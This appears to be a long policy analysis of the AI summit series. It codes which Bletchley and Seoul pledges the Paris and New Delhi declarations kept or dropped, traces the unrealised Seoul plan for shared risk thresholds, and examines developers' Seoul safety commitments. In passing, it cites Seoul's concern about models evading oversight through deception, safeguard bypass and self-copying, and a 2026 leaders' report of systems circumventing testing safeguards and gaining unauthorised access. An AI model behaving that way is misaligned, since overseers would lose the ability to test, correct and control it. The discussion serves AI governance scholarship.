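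The two governments that refused to endorse the Paris statement had created the first two AI safety institutes. Their refusals do not explain why the remaining endorsers said so little, since most of the countries behind the Seoul ministers' statement also endorsed the Paris one. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) shows that the total was 58 countries, because it includes Cambodia and counts Estonia once. Cambodia had not endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul documents.

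### Each pledge, coded

The table places the twelve Bletchley and Seoul pledges on a scale from reviewed to dropped. A few entries are arguable. The leaders at Seoul never identified the research network as a Bletchley pledge, but someone could still call it "reaffirmed" because the annex names the Bletchley summit in its opening sentence. The British evaluation process counts as cited only because the annex names the document that contains it. The Paris promise to continue work on transparency shares little more than a topic with Bletchley's risk-based policies, though a generous reader might treat it as an echo of them. On these codings, the Seoul governments dropped none of the seven Bletchley pledges, while the Paris endorsers dropped ten of the twelve earlier pledges.

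| Pledge | Made at | Seoul texts, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Bletchley | Echoed: a network "among key partners" | Dropped |
| Build risk-based national policies, with tools for safety testing | Bletchley | Echoed: "risk-based approaches" and frameworks for managing risk | Dropped |
| Share the results of model evaluations where safe | Bletchley | Cited: the annex names the testing statement | Dropped |
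| Build an evaluation process at the UK AI Safety Institute | Bletchley | Cited: same reference, with praise for institutes in general | Dropped |
| Support independent testing of companies' next models | Bletchley | Echoed: "credible external evaluations" | Dropped |
| Support an independent "State of the Science" report | Bletchley | Reviewed: ministers note the interim report | Dropped |
| Return to more ambitious safety policies | Bletchley | Echoed: developers volunteer to withhold models that exceed their thresholds | Dropped |
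| Develop a network for AI safety science and report progress | Seoul | Made here | Dropped |
| Identify thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | Made here | Dropped |
| Share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines | Seoul | Made here | Dropped |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Made here | Cited: "voluntary commitments" |
| Withhold any model whose risks stay above the developer's thresholds | Seoul | Made here | Cited: same phrase |

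## What did the New Delhi declaration say about earlier pledges?

The New Delhi Declaration does not name Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The only summit mentioned in the full text is the AI Impact Summit itself (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Seoul leaders had named Bletchley, and the Paris endorsers had named both earlier summits, so India's declaration was the first in the series to omit all its predecessors. It also does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier", "threshold", "testing" or "evaluation", so a search for the vocabulary of almost any Bletchley or Seoul pledge finds nothing.

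The hosts knew the earlier pledges. India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement with its threshold pledge, and the Paris statement.

### The nearest links to the past

In the preamble, the endorsers promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". That phrase covers the earlier AI summits, but also the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct and nearly any other initiative. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, called the lack of any reference to the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance "particularly striking". The Paris endorsers had reaffirmed their commitment to both, and a UN resolution had since established them, which the New Delhi endorsers could have reported in a single clause.

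The conclusion includes the words "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". "Remain" implies an earlier commitment, but an aspiration to realise the benefits of AI isn't a specific pledge that readers could look up.

The most likely link to Seoul is in the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks. On the surface, the quoted phrase could well allude to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily on the same subject and which the Paris endorsers had called "voluntary commitments" a year earlier.

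But "industry-led" and "voluntary" describe only who acts and on what legal footing, not what the developers promised at Seoul. The phrase would fit the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments equally well, and TIME reported that those made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts at coordination either. The sentence could read the same if the Seoul summit had never taken place. A declaration echoes a pledge only if it repeats part of the pledge's substance, so both of the developers' pledges count as dropped at New Delhi.

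The next paragraph of the declaration is closer to an earlier pledge. The endorsers recognise "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, so this comes close to the Seoul ministers' plan to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines. The project's history strengthens the link. Tejas Bharadwaj, writing in the same Carnegie India collection as Nidhi Singh, traced it to a proposal from the summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI. The group had called it the "AI Safety Commons" and wanted a global repository for testing and evaluating AI systems in the Global South. The Commons may go further than the Seoul plan, since it is meant for everyone, while the ministers meant to share through their institutes.

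The table gives the closest wording in the declaration for nine of the fifteen earlier pledges.

| Earlier pledge | Closest wording at New Delhi | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines (Seoul) | Trusted AI Commons: "tools, benchmarks and best practices" | Echoed |
| Support digital public goods through a Public Interest AI platform (Paris) | Charter and platforms for access to AI resources | Echoed, though arguably only a shared topic |
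| Publish a safety framework; withhold models above thresholds (Seoul, two pledges) | "industry-led voluntary measures" | Dropped |
| Support a frontier safety research network; develop a network for AI safety science (Bletchley and Seoul) | "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" | Dropped: the network is for using AI in research |
| Build risk-based national policies (Bletchley) | "appropriate policy frameworks" | Dropped |
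| Support a "State of the Science" report (Bletchley) | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" | Dropped |
| Initiate a global dialogue and a scientific panel (Paris) | "existing international and other initiatives" | Dropped |

The New Delhi declaration has no wording close to that of the other six pledges. These are the threshold pledge, the three Bletchley plans on testing and evaluation, the promise to return to more ambitious safety policies, and the Paris promise on information integrity and transparency. In total, the declaration drops thirteen pledges and echoes two, and it does not cite, reaffirm or review any of them.

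The declaration's oddest omission is the scientific report. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a new edition came out shortly before the summit, and Yoshua Bengio presented it in New Delhi.

Press summaries make the declaration seem to build on earlier ones more than it does. Fortune listed "ethical safeguards and transparency" among the declaration's ambitions, which would have echoed the Paris promise to continue work on transparency, but the words "ethical," "safeguards" and "transparency" do not appear in the text. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) linked the declaration to a list of safety risks, "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but the endorsers named none of them.

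### Paris, one year on

A new agenda might explain why the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention Bletchley and Seoul, but it is a weaker explanation for what was left out from the Paris summit, which India co-chaired and which had many of the same themes. The declaration names none of the three initiatives that Sunil Abraham lists among the Paris outcomes: the Public Interest AI platform, an observatory on AI's energy use in partnership with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and the labour market.

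The New Delhi declaration does cover the subjects of the earlier pledges. The endorsers recognise AI's "growing demands" on energy and "underscore the importance" of efficient systems. According to Abraham, France co-chaired the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, so the previous host helped prepare this part of the summit, yet the declaration does not mention its observatory. On labour, the endorsers take note of principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development. The Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026), an Indian government publication, says that the International Labour Organisation helped produce a playbook of this kind. The declaration does not link the playbook to the Paris network of labour observatories, though it could easily have done so in a sentence.

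To widen access to AI resources, the New Delhi declaration has two new initiatives where Paris had the Public Interest AI platform. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI, and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to "foundational AI resources". Their purpose overlaps with the platform's, so the table lists them as a possible echo, but the overlap should carry little weight. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, welcomed the attention to open-source AI but found no concrete commitments to it or to the digital commons.

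The New Delhi declaration names no future meeting, although Switzerland had announced that it would host the next summit. Its endorsers look forward to "continued cooperation", whereas the Paris endorsers had listed four outside events where they could follow up on their commitments.

### The drafts

The final text's omission of earlier summits did not result from last-minute bargaining, even though India's government held the text back for a day. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, already leaves out the earlier summits and has the same paragraphs in the same order as the final text. The version that the Council circulated three days later for EU endorsement has the same wording.

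The drafters made five small changes between those drafts and the published declaration, besides filling in the list of endorsers. They removed a placeholder for the number of countries, changed "centered" to the British spelling, added a comma, and corrected two errors in the sentence about existing initiatives, the only one that touches on earlier work. They changed "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", but left the sentence's content unchanged.

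There is little evidence about the drafting before 10 February. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), which the Austrian parliament lists, shows that the Commission was preparing in mid-January to discuss "a statement or declaration" with India. The form of the text was apparently still undecided five weeks before the summit. The February draft is marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. That version does not seem to be public, and it could have mentioned Bletchley or Seoul.

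The evidence about the word "safety" is better. The working group used it in its own name and in the name of its proposed Commons. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing from an advisory firm, reports that the AI Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons during negotiations. The draft of 10 February already has the new name, so negotiators must have made the change before then. The declaration's section heading also uses "Secure" where the working group used "Safe".

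The Indian government probably did not dislike the word "safety", since its own *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published three months before the summit, are subtitled "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation". Other governments had been moving away from the word. Bharadwaj recounts that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A generous reader could therefore treat "security" in the New Delhi text as the new word for "safety". That reading would not change the coding, because the endorsers only recognise the importance of security and promise no testing, thresholds or research on it.

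### What the verbs leave for Geneva

The declaration presents ten initiatives, counting each charter, platform, set of principles, playbook and guidance note separately. The endorsers "take note of" seven of them and "recognize" the other three: the Trusted AI Commons, its guidance note, and the guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI. The declaration labels eight of the ten "voluntary". The other two are playbooks, which could not oblige anyone to follow them.

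For some of the initiatives, the neutral phrase "take note of" seems to describe governments' positions accurately. Nidhi Singh says that twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, while the Central Bureau of Communication says that 22 countries supported it. The ministry currently lists 90 countries and two organisations as endorsers of the declaration, so roughly a quarter of those that took note of the Charter had backed it. DGA Group says that the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from specific deliverables that it thought duplicated UN mechanisms.

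Two sentences go slightly further. In one, the endorsers recognise that the principles on resilient and efficient AI "would guide us", the only place where they describe an initiative as shaping their own conduct. In the other, which contains the declaration's only "we will", they say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. It is hard to imagine evidence that a government had failed to do this.

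This leaves little to check at the Geneva summit in 2027, though a later declaration can still report on a product that nobody promised to deliver. Swiss drafters could say whether the Trusted AI Commons, which DGA Group noted had yet to launch publicly when the New Delhi summit closed, exists by then and who uses it. If it doesn't exist, they could not say which government was responsible, because the New Delhi declaration assigns no tasks.

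The working-group papers do not make up for what the declaration omits. IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, has twelve documents, including the declaration, the Charter, a framework for the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance. None of the titles refers to an earlier summit, and "safety" appears only in "AI and Child Safety". Even if the framework or the Charter explicitly renewed a Seoul pledge, the declaration's score would not change, because its endorsers only recognised or took note of these papers. The renewal would bind, at most, the smaller group that had backed the paper itself.

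### What the silence bought

One reading is that India left earlier summits out of the declaration to gain broader support. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed it. Russia had endorsed no earlier summit text, China had stayed out of the Seoul texts, and the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to endorse the Paris statement. Naming any previous summit would have pointed to a document that at least one of the four had not endorsed.

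The timing only partly fits this reading. India's government said it delayed publication by a day to maximise the number of signatories, Free Malaysia Today reported, but the wording had been settled for more than a week by then. The extra day may have won signatures, though any concessions on substance to win support were made before 10 February. DGA Group believes that outside pressure softened some provisions. It gives two examples, neither of which concerns the earlier summits: the renamed Commons and the absence of "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address.

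Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as proof of how little the text demanded. She told Agence France-Presse that it showed an "AI-industry approved" agenda. Brookings was more hopeful and suggested that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation even while it rejected global governance of AI. Both explanations account for the declaration's soft verbs better than for its omission of the earlier summits. A clause "noting" those summits would have committed Russia or the United States to nothing, and most endorsers accepted the same wording for a Charter they had not joined. If India left the summits out to win more endorsements, it probably conceded more than it needed to.

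The main defence of the declaration, made by Singh, is that India was entitled to begin again. She argues that the summit established the spread of AI and development outcomes as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation", rather than matters to take up once safety questions are settled. Countries that mostly adopt AI have different problems from those that build it. About sixty of the endorsers had never endorsed Bletchley, so asking them to report on a research network for frontier safety would have been strange. Bharadwaj adds that the proposed Safety Commons shows India is still interested in safety, although it did not push for the word "safety" in the declaration.

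This is a good argument for the declaration's choice of subjects. It works less well for the 25 governments, including India's, that had endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, because they had made pledges and could have accounted for them in a separate paragraph. It is also debatable how new a start New Delhi was. Although most of the pledges were not carried over, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with the same move from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

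Singh wants the platforms launched in New Delhi to become operational and outlast the summit. DGA Group expects governments and companies to try to show progress on the two Commons, the Charter and the companies' commitments. But if each host can start over without mentioning earlier pledges, Switzerland could leave the New Delhi platforms out of the Geneva declaration, as India left the Paris observatories out of its own.

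## What happened to Seoul's plan for shared risk thresholds?

The Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe AI risk was more specific than most summit pledges because it listed partners and set a target date. When that date arrived nine months later, no government had published a proposal. Later summit declarations dropped the plan, but the idea returned in 2025 as a public campaign for "red lines" and again in 2026, when about twenty national leaders called for tighter control of frontier AI.

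### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In this debate, a threshold is a point set in advance beyond which a developer or government must take further steps, such as adding safeguards or halting a release. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of a harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. The paper uses "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though it notes that the term has no universally accepted definition.

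One danger the Seoul ministers named was that AI could help people make biological weapons. A capability threshold for this danger might be a model's ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. Testers can check for that fairly directly by giving the model tasks or watching novices work with it.

To use invented figures, a risk threshold might be that releasing a model must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. To check that, testers would also have to estimate how many groups would attempt an attack and how often the model's help would turn a failure into a success. If ten groups tried each year, the model could raise each group's chance of success by only about one in a million without exceeding the limit, and no trial with volunteers could detect a change that small.

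Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds a month after the Seoul summit and concluded that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. They also described how a regulator could use risk thresholds indirectly, by deciding how much risk is tolerable, working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and testing only for those.

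### What the ministers wrote

In paragraph 1.2 of their AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers acknowledge that governments have a role in identifying thresholds, in partnership with companies, civil society, academia and "the international community". They also list criteria for assessing risk, including a model's safeguards, foreseeable misuses and reach as well as its capabilities.

In paragraph 1.3, for example, the ministers recognise that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This outlines a capability threshold but doesn't define "meaningfully". Somebody would still have to decide how much help counts, compared with what a library or search engine already offers, and whether to assume the person receiving it is a novice or a trained chemist.

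In paragraph 1.4, the ministers add a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is harder to test than what it can do when asked. The ministers also call for more data on highly autonomous systems. Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks.

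The plan is in paragraph W3, near the end. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia on both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They intend to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks.

Because of the words "absent appropriate mitigations", the thresholds would have marked only the point at which a model needs safeguards. A developer could still have released a model beyond that point once the safeguards were in place. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, therefore overstated the plan, since a red line, as Schuett and colleagues use the term, allows no such release.

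### How governments presented it

The UK government described the plan more firmly in its press release than the ministers had in their statement.

| | Ministers' statement | UK press release |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking | "plan to collaborate" in order "to identify thresholds" | "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" |
| Common to all endorsers? | No explicit answer | Yes: "shared" |
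| Output before Paris | "proposals for consideration" | Proposals "for discussion" |
| Firmness of the date | An "ambition" | An "ambition" |

The release is accurate about the date, and its subheading correctly says that nations had signed up to developing proposals. But it exaggerates by calling the thresholds "shared" and by claiming an agreement to develop them. Ministers never wrote "shared", and their reference in paragraph 1.2 to managing risks "in our respective jurisdictions" would also fit a set of national thresholds. The word is still a fair guess at what they had in mind, since a joint effort to identify thresholds would most naturally lead to common ones. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, went further in the same release, saying "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe."

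Two months later, the OECD's secretariat also used the stronger version. In its invitation to the *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, it wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". That sentence merges the ministers' plan with the developers' separate promise to set thresholds for their own models.

The ministers' promise was modest. The 27 countries and the EU, without China, hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, but they did not promise to adopt any threshold. Strictly speaking, they could have broken the plan only by failing to collaborate. A fairer test is whether governments had proposals to consider by the time of Paris, as the ministers had hoped.

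### Between Seoul and Paris

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, did the most visible work. Its consultation opened on 26 July 2024, and the secretariat later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. The invitation, sent on behalf of the three chairs of an OECD expert group, cited Seoul as background but did not mention any request from the Seoul ministers. It described the results as material for "further research, analysis, and products", not as a draft for governments to consider.

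Forty-five people replied to the consultation. Alongside it, Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford, invited 379 experts to take a survey. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

Some of the answers supported the ministers' approach. Respondents wanted internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14) and thought panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them (1.08). They were evenly split on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release (0.00), mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk. But the survey's thirteen questions covered who should set thresholds, what qualities they should have and what should follow from crossing one, not where the limit for a particular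 danger should lie, so even unanimous answers would not have produced a proposal. Schuett and colleagues also warned that a survey devoted to thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

The researchers presented preliminary results on 14 November 2024 to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the meeting summary from the OECD (2025), some participants questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. They thought a threshold might make sense where risk rises steeply past a certain value, as with speed limits, but doubted it would suit every context. Others pointed to a large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure. The full survey results came out in August 2025, six months after the date the ministers had set.

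*AI risk thresholds*, by Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, was the closest thing to a draft. It recommended that governments agree on interim thresholds at the Paris summit and refine them later. These would cover a model's ability to help with "bio-synthesis", to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code, combined with a ceiling on the computing power used in training. Özcan argued that expert consensus had been good enough for interim limits in radiology and food safety, where experimental data were also limited at first. But Özcan's first recommendation was that governments agree that they needed common thresholds, which suggests that they were not yet exchanging drafts.

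Academic proposals continued after the deadline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the month after the Paris summit, recommended that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. The ministers' phrase about "meaningfully" assisting weapons makers would probably not meet that standard.

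There is no trace of an intergovernmental proposal before Paris. Governments could have exchanged one privately, since the ministers wanted proposals "for consideration" and did not say they would publish them. The best evidence against this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, which would probably have known of one. At the Paris summit, they brought experts together to discuss thresholds, with participants from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. Ministers had hoped to finish this work before the summit, but in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD post about the session, the organisers wrote that the discussions there "started this urgent process". They listed how to build consensus as an open question and invited anyone working on the subject to email the British technology department.

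Neither the Élysée's Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. A week before the New Delhi declaration, the international network of AI institutes announced agreement on some principles for evaluating models, including reproducibility and transparency, as MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports. These principles concern how to measure a model, and a government could follow all of them without deciding what result would be too dangerous.

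The International AI Safety Report could not provide shared thresholds either. Schuett and colleagues counted its interim edition among the Seoul documents that showed growing interest in thresholds. But according to the OECD's summary of Yoshua Bengio's presentation to the November meeting, the report was meant to support policymakers with expert information and evidence. Experts at that meeting wanted reports on the science to be clearly separate from reports on policy responses. Setting a threshold involves both science and policy, because evidence can show how likely a harm is, but somebody still has to decide how much of it to accept.

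### From thresholds to red lines

The idea returned in September 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a UN meeting in New York, according to its press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The call's stated reasons included engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control.

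Like the Seoul plan, the campaign sought common limits by a set date. But its signatories wanted outright prohibitions, whereas the ministers had wanted to define the points at which safeguards become necessary. The signatories also signed as individuals, so their letter committed no government. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), they wanted red lines to build on and enforce existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

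*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces attempts to set AI thresholds back to the ministers' statement and the developers' commitments at Seoul, and treats the red-lines campaign as part of the same effort. It describes the resulting definitions as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". More than two years after Seoul, researchers were still mostly describing dangerous abilities in words, much as paragraph 1.3 had done.

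The campaign's workshops converged on six areas, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026): mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. The study found little national law that negotiators could copy, especially on the gravest harms. The prohibitions that exist in the twenty jurisdictions mostly cover particular uses of general-purpose AI. A red line on capabilities would instead require a developer to show before release that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whatever its users intend.

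With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement. On 24 November the UN secretary-general was still urging them to establish safeguards within a year, a timetable that would run well past the campaign's deadline (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). By then, two of the campaign's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had turned to a narrower demand. In September they joined the call in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

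### What governments did in 2026

Governments have come closest to reviving the Seoul plan in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. The leaders who signed it call for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

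An institution can only do that if somebody has already set the thresholds, and the leaders do not propose any. They also do not say who should draft them, although they want the institution to be able to "set standards", which might include thresholds. As in 2024, the press account is firmer than the document. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote of "agreed-upon thresholds", but the word "agreed" does not appear in the leaders' text.

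The leaders' call echoes the ministers' plan, but they do not mention Seoul or any other AI summit. One of their reasons for acting comes almost directly from the Seoul statement, which listed "safeguard circumvention" among the ways a model could pose a severe risk. The leaders reported in 2026 that they had recently seen capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Governments had no common threshold at the time for judging whether the risk had become severe.

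Finland's list has 20 countries, only nine of which were among the 27 behind the Seoul plan: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed. The other eleven countries, including Norway, Finland and South Africa, had not endorsed the ministers' statement in their own names, though five of them belong to the EU, which had. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, is not on the list. A day later, Stanciuc gave the total as 21. Another country may have joined overnight, or somebody may have counted Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

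UN human rights chief Volker Türk also called for common safety limits and independent verification that month, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That too was a request to governments, and it left them to work out the limits.

### Why no proposal came

The most obvious explanation is scientific difficulty, and it is partly right. At the Paris session, experts compared AI with aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours. Nobody has comparable data on frontier models, because they are new, change constantly and have many uses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, quoted the Seoul ministers' goal and found that no one had yet published a single authoritative set of thresholds that met it. They called government thresholds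 "vague or high-level" and recommended probabilistic models that combine many kinds of evidence, since a capability test alone gives little information about actual harm.

Defining thresholds more precisely does not necessarily make them more useful. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a "specification problem" with red lines: the more exactly a threshold is defined, the less closely it matches the danger it is supposed to capture. For instance, a minimum score on a virology exam would be easy to enforce, but a model could pass the exam and still be useless to an attacker working in a laboratory. One interviewee considered red lines the crudest possible form of supervision but also the most trustworthy.

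The state of the science explains why governments had no numerical risk threshold in February 2025, but not why they had no draft at all. The ministers had asked only for proposals, and rough ones were available. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Western and Chinese scientists had agreed on five red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. As Schuett and colleagues report, one was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Governments could have proposed that red line as a starting point, though it was vague. At the Paris session, someone also objected that the nuclear industry had been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

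A better explanation is that nobody had the job of writing one. The scientific report was due by the same date and came out on time. It had a chair and a team of writers, who had a draft to show the OECD's experts by November. The threshold plan had a list of partners but no lead government, secretariat or meeting schedule. The OECD and the British institute took up parts of the work, but neither had a mandate to draft for the 27 countries.

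The comparison is imperfect because the report was an easier task. Scientists can summarise evidence and record where they disagree, but setting a threshold requires a judgement about how much danger people should tolerate. Governments might have failed to agree on one even with a good secretariat, although they would at least have had a document to debate.

Governments' reliance on developers probably made shared thresholds less urgent. Developers had already promised to set thresholds for their own models, and Donelan said companies would decide when to withhold a model while countries would decide when risks become severe. By the Paris summit, only the companies had produced results. Jackson and colleagues found that most thresholds for AI-enabled cyber risk are now in developers' own frameworks. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since no minister is on record as saying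 that developers' thresholds made common ones unnecessary.

If governments did leave setting thresholds to companies, they went against expert opinion. Of the 98 statements in the survey, respondents most firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43). They also rejected leaving it to companies for now and handing it to governments later (−1.03). That is roughly what has happened so far, although some governments have put thresholds into their own laws. Conflicts of interest were among respondents' greatest worries (1.54).

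The survey also suggests that companies would have been difficult partners for the ministers, who had planned to identify risk thresholds together with the private sector. Respondents outside the private sector tended to favour deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70), while those inside it were close to neutral (−0.08). The sample was small, but the two groups did not agree on what risk thresholds were for.

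The plan lost political support too late for that to explain the missed deadline. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the Biden administration, which had endorsed the plan, was in power for almost all of the time available. Britain changed government in July 2024, but its institute was still working on thresholds the following February. Politics better explains what happened afterwards. After the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, the remaining endorsers showed no interest in taking over the plan.

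It is also the main obstacle now. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the 2026 call when the Dutch government published it. Most of the leading developers are based in those countries, so a threshold they ignored would cover few of the models it was meant for. Britain may try another route, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency.

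## Did any summit check whether AI developers kept their Seoul commitments?

AI developers' Seoul commitments were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, as was the ministers' threshold plan. No later summit reviewed the developers' commitments, and no official document reports which developers kept which promises. Developers discussed their safety frameworks at side events, and the Paris endorsers mentioned the commitments in passing, but neither led to a public finding about any company.

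| Occasion | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area conference, November 2024 | Developers discussed their frameworks with invited experts | Side event |
| Hotels around Paris, February 2025 | Developers presented frameworks away from the summit venue | Side event |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments "note the voluntary commitments" | Mention |
| New Delhi company commitments, February 2026 | Seven Seoul signatories made new pledges on other subjects | None of these |

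### What the developers promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments group eight numbered undertakings under three outcomes. Undertakings I to V cover risk management, VI covers accountability, and VII and VIII cover transparency to outsiders. The table summarises the copy kept by AGORA and adds what someone outside the company could verify.

| | Undertaking | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
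| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Test results, if the developer publishes them |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close each model comes | Whether thresholds exist, with reasons and examples |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Whether the explanation exists |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and withhold it if safeguards can't bring the risk down | The written process, but rarely the decision |
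| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Very little, since the text sets no amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | Only what the developer discloses |
| VII | Be open about I to VI, unless that adds risk or gives away sensitive commercial information | Whether public reports appear |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess risks and the framework | Whether the explanation exists |

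The developers also affirmed existing good practices, such as having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses and protecting unreleased models from theft.

The only deadline is in the introduction, where the developers promise to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" before the summit in France. "Demonstrate" is too strong, because a framework sets out what a company plans to do and can't show that the company did it. But publication is the easiest promise to check, since each company's framework was either public or not on the day of the summit.

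The boldest promise, in undertaking IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the developer can't keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The promise is much weaker in practice because each developer chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models exceed them. An outsider could show a breach only if a company released a model despite test results that put it over a threshold, and those results became public.

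The developers also reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes and the reasons in public updates. Suppose a company's first framework rules out releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a later version rules out only models that could help a trained chemist. The clause allows that change only if the company announces and explains it. Detecting an unannounced change requires someone to keep the old version and compare it with the new one.

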